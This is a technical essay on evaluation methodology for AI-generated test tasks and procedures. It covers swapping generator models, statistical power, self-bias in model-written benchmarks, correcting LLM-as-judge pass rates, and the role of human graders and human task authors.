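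Gemini would write five new test tasks per skill in the original mix of formats (61% yes/no, 16.5% free-form, the rest single words and rankings). The students would answer each task with and without Opus's procedure, which would take 2,400 answers. The comparison would show how much more Opus's procedures help on Opus's tasks than on Gemini's.

If the effect is smaller on Gemini's tasks even before training, the students' familiarity with Opus's traces can't be the reason. A drop that appears only after training is harder to interpret. Gemini's tasks would not resemble the training batch, so the trained students would lose the advantage of familiarity. But students may also need training before they can exploit a close fit between task and procedure.

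New traces take the longest because the students have to train again, which Strozzi estimates takes about a day for all three. Gemini would solve the 400 training tasks with Opus's procedures in its prompt. Opus might then filter out Gemini's traces on different tasks from its own, so a fair comparison would keep only the tasks where both models' traces passed and train a student on each set, which doubles the training. As with the missing control, the difference between the two students' procedure effects equals the difference between their lifts.

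| Gemini rewrites | New answers | Grading, per judge | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 procedures | 1,200 | $30–60 | 0 |
| 200 test tasks | 2,400 | $60–120 | 0 |
| Training traces, with matched filter | 2,400 | $60–120 | 6 |

The grading costs use Strozzi's estimate of $5 to $10 for a model to grade 200 answers.

Someone should read a sample of Gemini's output before running any of this, because the same kind of swap seemed to confirm Ballı's false result. Each generator also needs its own settings. Ballı warns that a Gemini model's hidden reasoning can use up its output limit and silently cut the answer short unless the researcher switches the reasoning off.

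### What changing one author at a time misses

Two authors interact when the effect of replacing one depends on who the other is. The fit between procedures and tasks is an interaction of this kind, and replacing one author at a time can't identify it. Suppose the procedure effects came out like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Opus's tasks | Gemini's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus's procedures | 0.065 | 0.025 |
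| Gemini's procedures | 0.025 | 0.065 |

In this example, replacing the author of either the tasks or the procedures lowers the effect by 0.040, but replacing both with Gemini leaves it at 0.065, because each author's procedures suit that author's tasks. Adding the two separate changes would wrongly predict an effect of 0.065 − 0.080 = −0.015.

The prediction of −0.015 would be right if Gemini wrote weaker procedures and, separately, tasks on which any procedure helps less. The first three cells would look the same under either explanation, so only the fourth can distinguish them. It takes just 1,200 more answers, which makes it worth including from the start.

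Traces and procedures can also interact. The trained students have seen hundreds of prompts containing Opus's procedures, so they may do worse with Gemini's simply because the layout is unfamiliar. If the untrained students do equally well with both sets but the trained students do worse with Gemini's, the unfamiliar layout becomes the likelier explanation.

Either model family could write the procedures, the test tasks and the traces, which gives eight combinations. Testing them all would require 8,400 new answers, including those from the untrained students, and grading these would cost about $210 to $420 per judge. Opus would still have written the training tasks and the procedures that accompanied them, and changing those would require still more training.

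### How much 200 tasks can show

Strozzi gives the standard error of a pass rate as about 3 percentage points. The formula √(p(1 − p)/200), where p is the pass rate, gives 3.2 points at 70% and 0.9 points at 98.5%.

A comparison of procedure effects on two separate sets of 200 tasks includes the error from both. If Gemini's tasks were about as noisy as Opus's, the standard error of the difference would again be roughly 0.027 at 4B and 0.043 at 2B. An experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference about 2.8 times its standard error. At 4B that is 0.076, more than the entire procedure effect of 0.065, so the task comparison could miss even the large bias of World B. About 720 tasks from each author would be enough to detect a difference of 0.04 at 4B.

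Comparing two lifts is harder still because it involves four procedure effects. With a standard error of 0.03 for each effect, detecting a difference of 0.04 between lifts would take about 3,500 tasks per author.

The procedure comparison is more precise because both versions use the same tasks, and only tasks where the verdict changes affect the difference. If the trained 4B student passed 12 tasks only with Opus's procedures and 2 only with Gemini's, the difference would be 0.05 with a standard error of 0.018. Replacing the procedures is the cheapest option and, at least for questions about them, also the most precise.

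However many tasks they write, two families give only a single difference, and a third might fall well outside the range they span.

### Two hundred flawed answers by a second author

The clearest direct test so far changed which model wrote the flawed answers that judges had to catch. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, GPT-4o wrote the flawed answers for a benchmark of 2,092 questions, each with one correct answer and one containing a planted error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote new flawed answers for 200 of those questions, while the questions, correct answers, error types and prompts stayed the same.

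GPT-4o also rated the flaws for subtlety on a five-point scale. Claude's flaws averaged 3.88, compared with 3.82 for GPT-4o's across the full benchmark. The table breaks down the average accuracy drop of 17.8 percentage points by judge and type of error, with 50 questions per type. The "Both orders" column uses all 200 questions and counts a judge as correct only if it chose the right answer in both orders.

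| Points lost by | Average | Both orders | Invented fact | Reversed logic | Overclaim | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.8 | 34.2 | 40.0 | 21.9 | 12.0 | 16.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 24.4 | 30.0 | 37.0 | 24.0 | 26.0 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4o | 24.2 | 32.0 | 38.0 | 22.0 | 17.0 | 12.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.0 | 19.1 | 31.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3 | 17.2 | 30.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
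| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.0 | 14.2 | 30.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.7 | 12.5 | 22.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Rank correlation | – | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.25 |

The bottom row compares the judges' rankings under the two authors, where 1 means the same order. The rankings were largely the same except on omissions, where the judges' scores on Claude's flaws were all within 10 points of one another. With 50 questions, their order there was mostly noise.

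The paper presents this as good news for comparisons between judges, which is true of rankings but not of the gaps between scores, which changed considerably. On invented facts, Llama lost 18 points more than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap between them grew by 18 points while their order stayed the same. A lift is a difference between scores, so it can change substantially even when the ranking is stable.

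Measured pass rates are a safer basis for matching the difficulty of Gemini's tasks to Opus's than a model's ratings. GPT-4o gave the two sets of flaws similar subtlety scores but then did far worse on Claude's.

GPT-4o doesn't seem to have had an advantage in judging its own items. On the full benchmark it came sixth of seven judges, and it was below the average of the five non-GPT judges at catching every type of error except omissions. A weak judge can still have an advantage on its own material, so this low rank doesn't rule one out. Llama is a better comparison, because the two judges were about equally accurate on GPT-4o's items (79% and 80%). When Claude wrote the items instead, GPT-4o lost an average of 24.2 points across the five measures and Llama lost 24.8. If GPT-4o had an advantage in catching flaws it had written, it should have lost more than Llama.

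Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost the least, 9.7 points, on flaws it had written itself. The smaller loss could reflect an advantage on its own material, but it was also the most accurate judge to begin with, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the next smallest loss, 12.0 points.

### Exam questions from the same documents

*IndustrialKnowEval* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced the model that wrote the questions, which is closer to what the running example needs. The benchmark has 43,282 questions about industrial engineering, all written by Alibaba's Qwen-Plus, and several of the tested models were also Qwen models. As a check, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 300 new questions from 100 of the same source texts with the same template. Twelve models answered both sets, and the team scored the multiple-choice answers without a model judge.

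The rank correlation between the two question sets was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.91). The two Qwen models scored 2.2 points lower on Qwen's questions than on Claude's, while the other ten models scored 0.5 points higher. Wang and colleagues detected no favouritism towards Qwen. The interval for the difference between the two groups (Qwen minus the others) runs from −6.4 to +1.1 points, so a sizeable Qwen advantage is unlikely, at least for these two models.

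The result may not carry over to Strozzi's tasks. Qwen-Plus and Claude had to base each question on a given passage, which left them less room for their own habits than Opus had when given only a skill to test. Even with 300 questions, the interval for a single model's change was about ±7 points.

### Crossing the authors of the answers

In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) had each of six judges score the output of each of five generators. The generators turned requests into lists of calls to software tools. A program also scored each list against a known correct one, and the team measured how closely the judges' scores matched the program's.

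On hard requests, when the judges couldn't see the correct list, the average match ranged from 70.6% for the weakest generator's answers to 84.3% for Llama 3.3 70B's. Changing the judge made less difference. For any one generator, the six judges were never more than 4.3 points apart.

Crossing generators with judges also revealed an interaction between the two. On those hard requests, GPT-5.4 was the best judge, or tied for best, for the other four generators. When GPT-5.4 had written the answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the program better, by 81.2% to 79.8%. Verma and colleagues also found a sign of self-preference in GPT-5.4's scores for the order of its own calls, though they noticed it only after the fact and couldn't rule out other explanations. An experiment with only one generator or one judge could not have revealed either pattern.

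The generators in this study wrote only the answers. All the requests came from a single synthetic pipeline, so any bias in them is the same in all 30 combinations, and the study can't show how using a different source of requests would change the results.

Researchers sometimes prepare for that test without reporting it. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied whether changing one trait of a simulated user also changes unrelated choices. They had DeepSeek write a second bank of test items but didn't use it in any of the reported analyses. They caution that items from any language model may carry associations that the tested models share.

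### Pooling several authors

Instead of measuring each author's bias, a researcher can mix authors in the hope that their biases offset one another. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, developed this approach for test-set self-bias, a model's tendency to score better on tests it wrote itself. They divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models, so that easy and hard tests would be comparable, and defined:

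self-bias = relative score on the model's own test − relative score on a human-written test

Across seven models, self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. Wrong answer keys accounted for 67% of the bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding, because a model that puts a mistake in the key tends to make the same mistake when taking the test. The choice of subject matter and writing style explained the rest. These shares are approximate because OpenAI's o3-mini stood in for human annotators in part of the analysis.

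Their remedy has four steps:

1. Every generator proposes topics and other attributes for the questions, and each one draws on the combined list.
2. The generators paraphrase one another's questions, so that no question set keeps a single style.
3. All the generators answer each question. The original author sees their answers and reasoning, then revises the key.
4. The team combines the tests, giving more weight to those whose model scores agree with the scores on the combined test. It recalculates the weights until they settle.

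Averaged over three subjects and two ways of writing tests, self-bias fell from 0.113 to about 0.01. The correlation between models' scores on the generated tests and on human-written ones rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The method uses about 30% more tokens.

Most of the improvement came from mixing the tests. With one of the two writing methods, the mathematics results were:

| Version | Self-bias | Correlation with human-written test |
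|---|---|---|
| One generator | 0.121 | 0.786 |
| After steps 1 to 3 | 0.100 | 0.837 |
| Tests mixed equally | 0.022 | 0.922 |
| Tests mixed by weight | 0.014 | 0.939 |

Much of the fall in self-bias is probably dilution. If three generators contribute equally, each model wrote only a third of the questions, so a self-bias of 0.100 should fall to about 0.033. Yuan and colleagues measured 0.031 with three generators. The better correlation with human-written tests is stronger evidence than the fall in self-bias that mixing generators makes a test more accurate.

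Weighting helps little when there are few generators. With three, it raised the correlation only from 0.909 to 0.912, compared with 0.937 to 0.955 with seven. Because weighting rewards agreement with the majority, it also risks giving less weight to a generator that lacks a habit most of the others share.

Paraphrasing alone lowered self-bias in mathematics only slightly, from 0.121 to 0.107, and made no difference in commonsense reasoning. The rewriter has its own style, and a faithful paraphrase keeps any trap the original author put in the question.

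Strozzi could use the pooling and the key-checking without the rest. Three model families could each write tasks for all 40 skills and solve one another's, and a person could read the tasks where their answers differ. Each task should be labeled with the family that wrote it, so that the procedure effect can still be calculated separately for each family.

### When two families agree

A second family is a weaker check if its writing resembles the first family's, and models from different companies can be surprisingly alike. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The responses formed two main clusters, the larger around time as a river and the other around time as a weaver. An Opus task and a Gemini task on reading metaphors could easily draw on the same few images.

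Models also share mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, at least 12 of the 18 models chose the same wrong answer on 6.8% of the items that a script could score. Some of those may be faults in Qwen-Plus's answer key rather than shared mistakes, and we can't tell which from the models' agreement alone.

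If the trained 4B student's procedure effect on a large set of Gemini tasks came out close to 0.065, that would be evidence against World B, in which the gain came from Opus's particular way of building tasks. The gain could still come from a habit both families share, such as planting the textbook mistake that a standard procedure warns about. If the effect fell to 0.02, the choice of model to write the tasks would clearly matter, but the experiment wouldn't show which family's tasks were closer to ordinary work. Finding that out would require tasks from outside the model families, such as ones written by people.

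## What human raters and human authors add

In a study like Strozzi's, people can grade the students' answers, check that the tasks and answer keys are sound, write reference answers for a judge, or write the tasks and procedures. Strozzi proposes only grading, which is the cheapest of the four and leaves everything Opus wrote in place.

| Human job | Effect on judge error | Effect on corpus error |
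|---|---|---|
| Grading answers | Measures and corrects it | None |
| Checking tasks and keys | Removes wrong verdicts that come from a wrong key | Finds faulty items, but not how many passes they added |
| Writing reference answers | Reduces it, mostly on questions the judge gets wrong | Replaces the answer key but not the task |
| Writing tasks or procedures | None | Measures it, by comparison with the model's versions |

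### Correcting a pass rate

A judge can fail a right answer or pass a wrong one. Its sensitivity is the share of right answers it passes, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers it fails. To estimate both, people grade a sample of answers that the judge has also graded. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

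p = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge passes 90% of answers, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, the corrected pass rate is (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.70 / 0.75 = 0.933. The judge understates the score because right answers are so much more common than wrong ones that it fails more right answers than it passes wrong ones. For a weaker student with a true pass rate below 0.80, the same judge overstates the score.

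When each of the judge's two error rates is the same with and without the procedure, the correction divides the observed effect by the denominator, here 0.75, so an effect of 0.065 becomes 0.087. Such errors make a procedure look less useful than it is.

Opus's error rates may well differ between the two prompts, though. The trained 2B student's pass rates were 0.815 without the procedure and 0.915 with it. If Opus passes every right answer and fails 90% of the wrong ones under both prompts, the corrected rates are 0.794 and 0.906, and the effect grows from 0.100 to 0.111. If Opus instead fails only half of the wrong answers that follow a procedure, because the steps make them look careful, the corrected rate with the procedure drops to 0.830 and the effect to 0.036. People would therefore have to estimate both error rates separately for each prompt, and for a lift they would have to do so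 both before and after training.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that applying the same correction to two models can make a comparison between them less accurate. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judges' raw verdicts put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates widened Gemma's apparent deficit to 33.0 and 21.8 points, and the confidence intervals excluded zero. With separate error rates, the estimates moved close to zero, but one interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points. These judges could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Opus and GPT-5.4 are probably much better at this on Strozzi's tasks, so the error from a shared correction should be smaller there.

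The error rates also depend on who wrote the answers. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, a model judge passed a statistical test for replacing a human grader when people had written the solutions, but failed it when language models had written them. The samples were small, but the result is a reason to calibrate a judge on the students' own answers rather than on whatever graded material is available.

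Strong students create another difficulty. Opus failed only 3 of the trained 4B student's 200 answers with the procedure. That is consistent with Opus catching three of four wrong answers, for a true pass rate of 0.98, or three of thirty, for a rate of 0.85. GPT-5.4 failed only four, so in the second case both models would have to miss many of the same wrong answers. People would need to read the passed answers to rule that out.

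### What 200 human grades would buy

Prediction-powered inference, a method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids estimating the two error rates. It takes the judge's pass rate on all the answers and adds the average difference between the human and the model verdict on a smaller sample:

estimate = judge's pass rate + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict)

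A pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. If people grade 100 answers, pass three that the judge failed and fail one that it passed, the correction is +0.02.

The choice between prediction-powered inference and the older formula depends on where the graded sample comes from. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can give wrong results when the graded sample differs from the test answers, for example by containing more wrong ones, whereas the older formula still works if the judge's error rates stay the same. Fiedler found prediction-powered inference steadier when the judge was poor, although on the biology questions three of its four intervals still missed the true difference. Strozzi's raters could draw their sample at random from the stored answers, which removes most of the reason to use the older formula.

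Strozzi estimates that people could grade 200 answers for $50 to $100. Suppose they grade 100 answers with the procedure and 100 without it, and disagree with Opus on 5%, which is within the range of disagreement between Opus and GPT-5.4. The correction to Opus's score in each condition then has a standard error of √(0.05/100), or 2.2 points. The estimate of the procedure's effect includes both corrections, so its standard error is 3.2 points and its 95% margin is about ±6 points. That is more than the 2B lift (4 points) and nearly as much as the other two lifts (7 and 7.5). If the aim is only to correct the score on these 200 tasks, the margin narrows to about ±4.4 points, because people would have graded half of the answers.

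A lift compares four groups of answers, so 200 grades would allow 50 per group and give the lift a margin of error of about ±12 points. If Strozzi spread the grades over all seven configurations and both prompts, each group would get about 14. The proposed check could find a gross failure of the judge, but it is unlikely to confirm or overturn a lift.

The price looks about right. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) report that their raters needed one to two minutes per item, and they paid participants in their main study $12.50 an hour. At that speed and wage, having one person grade each of 200 answers would cost $42 to $83.

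Two other ways of spending the money seem better. People could grade all 800 answers behind one student's lift for $200 to $400 at Strozzi's rate, which would leave no judge error to estimate. Or they could grade only the answers on which Opus and GPT-5.4 disagree. The untrained 4B model has 27 of these, which would cost about $7 to $14 to grade. Whether the 4B lift is nearer to 0.075 or 0.105 depends largely on those 27 grades. The cheaper option would miss mistakes that both judges made.

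### Why a judge may save few labels

A good judge should reduce the number of human grades that a study needs. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, worked out by how much. If ρ is the correlation between the human and the model verdicts, no unbiased method that uses only those verdicts can stretch the human grades by more than a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²)

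They then proved that ρ² is at most one half whenever the judge agrees with people at least half the time but no more often than the tested model is right. The factor is then at most 2, so even unlimited model verdicts can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

Strozzi's students fall on both sides of this condition. If a judge has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.95, the factor is about 5 for a student that gets 59% of tasks right, about as many as the untrained 0.8B model passed with the procedure. The factor is only about 1.25 for a student that gets 98.5% right, like the trained 4B student, so 100 human grades with the judge's help are worth about 125 without it. A judge helps least with the highest-scoring students because it makes more mistakes than they do.

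On two public benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues found that using a model as a judge could reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed by less than a factor of two, except when leading models judged a much weaker one. This limit would not apply to tasks that are much easier to grade than to do.

A high agreement rate with human raters is little evidence that a judge is unbiased. A judge that agrees with people 95% of the time can still misstate a pass rate by up to 5 percentage points if all its errors go the same way. The difference between two systems' pass rates could be off by up to 10 points if the errors raise one and lower the other. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, includes a fairly careful version of the usual check. At least two people labelled each of 300 answers, and the judge matched them on 92.67%. However, all 300 answers came from GPT-5.2, so the figure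 can't show whether the judge treats other systems the same way.

### Reference answers and answer keys

A judge can also do better if someone gives it a correct answer to compare against. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, measured how much this helps. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full solutions, and each took about an hour, including checks. The team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people graded each of the 1,200 answers as "correct", "incorrect" or "not sure". The team dropped the 14% of answers on which the graders reached no clear verdict.

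Five of the six models then served as judges, with either no reference, their own answer as the reference, or the human-written reference. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the human verdicts (Cohen's kappa), split by whether GPT-4o had answered the question correctly.

| Reference | Choosing between two answers: GPT-4o had been right | GPT-4o had been wrong | Grading one answer: GPT-4o had been right | GPT-4o had been wrong |
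|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Human-written | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

Without a correct reference, GPT-4o was a poor judge of questions it couldn't answer. Using its own wrong answer as the reference made it even worse at choosing between two answers. The human reference corrected most of this problem, and it also narrowed the gap between how leniently models graded themselves and other models.

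A reference answer helps a judge mainly by being correct. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges averaged a kappa of 0.69 with human references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers after people had checked them, and 0.46 with no reference. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that checking a model's references is enough, though they warn that a judge's own references may strengthen its self-preference. The checking is necessary because 15 of the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the MT-Bench questions were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

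References don't always help this much. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on second-language teaching, the best judge had a reference and matched human raters on 91.1% of verdicts. But judges that had a reference and also had to reason step by step did worse than judges with a plain prompt and no reference.

Opus can presumably solve nearly all of Strozzi's tasks, so new reference answers would change few verdicts. They would matter on tasks that Opus misunderstood, where the expected answer and the verdict could contain the same mistake. A person looking for such tasks should solve each of the 200 before reading Opus's answer, because a fluent wrong solution is easy to accept.

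Human checking can also change how a whole dataset should be interpreted. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), Kanaan, Lee and colleagues asked four models to write misleading stories about recent events, and GPT-4o-mini accepted 8,201 of them as believable and likely to spread. Two people then checked 150 of the accepted stories and classed 114 as true, 28 as unverifiable, 8 as misleading and none as verifiably false. Other models that rated these stories as fairly credible were therefore not accepting falsehoods. Regrading their ratings would not have exposed the problem. The team reinterpreted the comparison and built a separate set of 196 explicitly false notices for its main experiment.

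### How reliable the raters are

All these corrections treat the human verdict as true, but on some questions people barely agree with one another. Morabito and colleagues had three people rate 54 submissions for each of three tasks and compared their ratings with GPT-5's. They report the average correlation between pairs of raters, and the correlation between GPT-5's ratings and the average of the three raters.

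These figures aren't directly comparable, because an average of three ratings is less noisy than a single rating. If GPT-5 agreed with each person as well as the people agreed with each other, its correlation with their average would be r / √((1 + 2r)/3), where r is the correlation between pairs of raters. The third column gives this value, which is a fairer standard for comparison.

| Task | Between two people | Expected of one more person, against the average | GPT-5, against the average |
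|---|---|---|---|
| Recreating an image | 0.387 | 0.50 | 0.575 |
| Job application message | 0.280 | 0.39 | 0.171 |
| Funny acronyms | 0.226 | 0.32 | 0.156 |

Morabito and colleagues average the correlations across tasks, get 0.298 for people and 0.301 for GPT-5, and conclude that GPT-5 agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. That conclusion seems too generous, because by the fairer standard GPT-5 was slightly better than another person at comparing images but about half as good on the two writing tasks. With 54 submissions per task, each correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.13, so the shortfall on any one task could be due to chance.

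People agree more on professional questions with detailed marking criteria. In *PRBench* (2025), kappa was 0.589 between two experts and about 0.60 between the better model judges and the experts. Strozzi's yes/no tasks should produce higher agreement than either study, but the free-form tasks, such as explaining a metaphor, may not.

The form of the question also affects how often human raters agree. When Kanaan and colleagues asked two people to rate the trustworthiness of 180 stories from 1 to 5, they gave the same score only 46.1% of the time. When the task was to pick the more trustworthy of two stories, two annotators agreed on 87% of 200 pairs. The ratings also gave only weak support to GPT-4o-mini's rule for accepting stories. The area under the curve was 0.594, so a randomly chosen accepted story outscored a randomly chosen rejected one about 59% of the time, counting ties as half,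 compared with 50% for guessing. Strozzi did not run this kind of test on Opus's filter for the training traces.

Random human error does limited harm. A rater who misjudges 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones would shrink a procedure effect by a tenth, from 0.065 to about 0.059. Raters' expectations are more dangerous because they can push all the errors in one direction. In the main experiment by Morabito and colleagues, 162 people worked with a chatbot after reading a description that matched, overstated or understated its ability. Those who read the overstated description rated the model higher beforehand, and the gap had not fully closed after three tasks. Strozzi's graders should therefore not know which student wrote an answer or whether that student had a procedure. Hiding whether there was a procedure is hard, since many answers walk through the steps, and some of the trained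 4B student's answers mention a "skill block" even when there was none.

Some raters may also ask a chatbot. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West estimated that between a third and just under half of the crowd workers they had hired to summarise texts used a language model to do it. That was a writing task and the figure is old, so it is only a rough guide to the risk in grading. Krumdick and colleagues barred their graders from using chatbots. Morabito and colleagues added a button to their online study that only automated browsers would find, and hidden keywords that would show up in the logs of anyone who pasted in the page. Neither precaution would catch someone who reads an answer on one screen and consults ChatGPT on another. That grader's verdict would be a second GPT verdict labelled as human, and it would repeat any mistakes that GPT-5.4 had already made.

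### Test tasks written by people

With human authors, we could measure Δ(Opus, people, Opus; J), the procedure effect on tasks that no model wrote. The authors would work from Strozzi's original short descriptions of the skills without seeing Opus's procedures or tasks. Asking them for cases from their own work or reading would help, because textbook examples contain the same traps that a model has learned to include. They could not use chatbots, and a second person would solve each task without seeing the answer key.

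Several authors would be better than one. If ten people each wrote 20 tasks, the results would show how much the procedure effect varies from author to author.

The students would then answer the new tasks with and without Opus's procedures. In World A, where Opus's tasks are fair, the trained 4B student should again gain about 6.5 points from the procedure. In World B, where the gain comes from how Opus built its tasks, it should gain about half a point. If the new tasks were about as noisy as the old ones, a true effect of 6.5 points would produce a statistically significant gain more than nine times in ten. Directly comparing the procedure's effect on the two sets of tasks would be as imprecise as with Gemini's tasks. The measured effect might also rise if people wrote harder tasks, because the student already scores close to the maximum on Opus's tasks.

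Testing the untrained students as well would make it possible to measure the lift on tasks from outside the training batch. If that lift stayed near 7 points, near-copies of training tasks could not explain it. If it vanished, the cause could be either that the tasks no longer resembled the training tasks or that they no longer fit the procedures as well. Forty procedures written by people would help separate these causes, because they would change the fit on Opus's tasks without changing how closely those tasks resemble the training tasks.

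Writing costs far more than grading. Krumdick and colleagues needed an hour per question. At that rate, 200 tasks would take 200 hours, or $2,500 at $12.50 an hour, and specialists charge more. Short reasoning questions should be quicker to write. Human authors can also fit tasks to procedures, as some of the SkillsBench contributors seem to have done, so the instructions they are given matter as much as their being human.

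Human-written tasks would also help interpret a disagreement between model families. Suppose the procedure effect were 0.065 on Opus's tasks and 0.025 on Gemini's. A result near 0.025 on tasks people drew from their own work would suggest that Opus's tasks exaggerate the benefit, and a result near 0.065 would suggest that Gemini's understate it.
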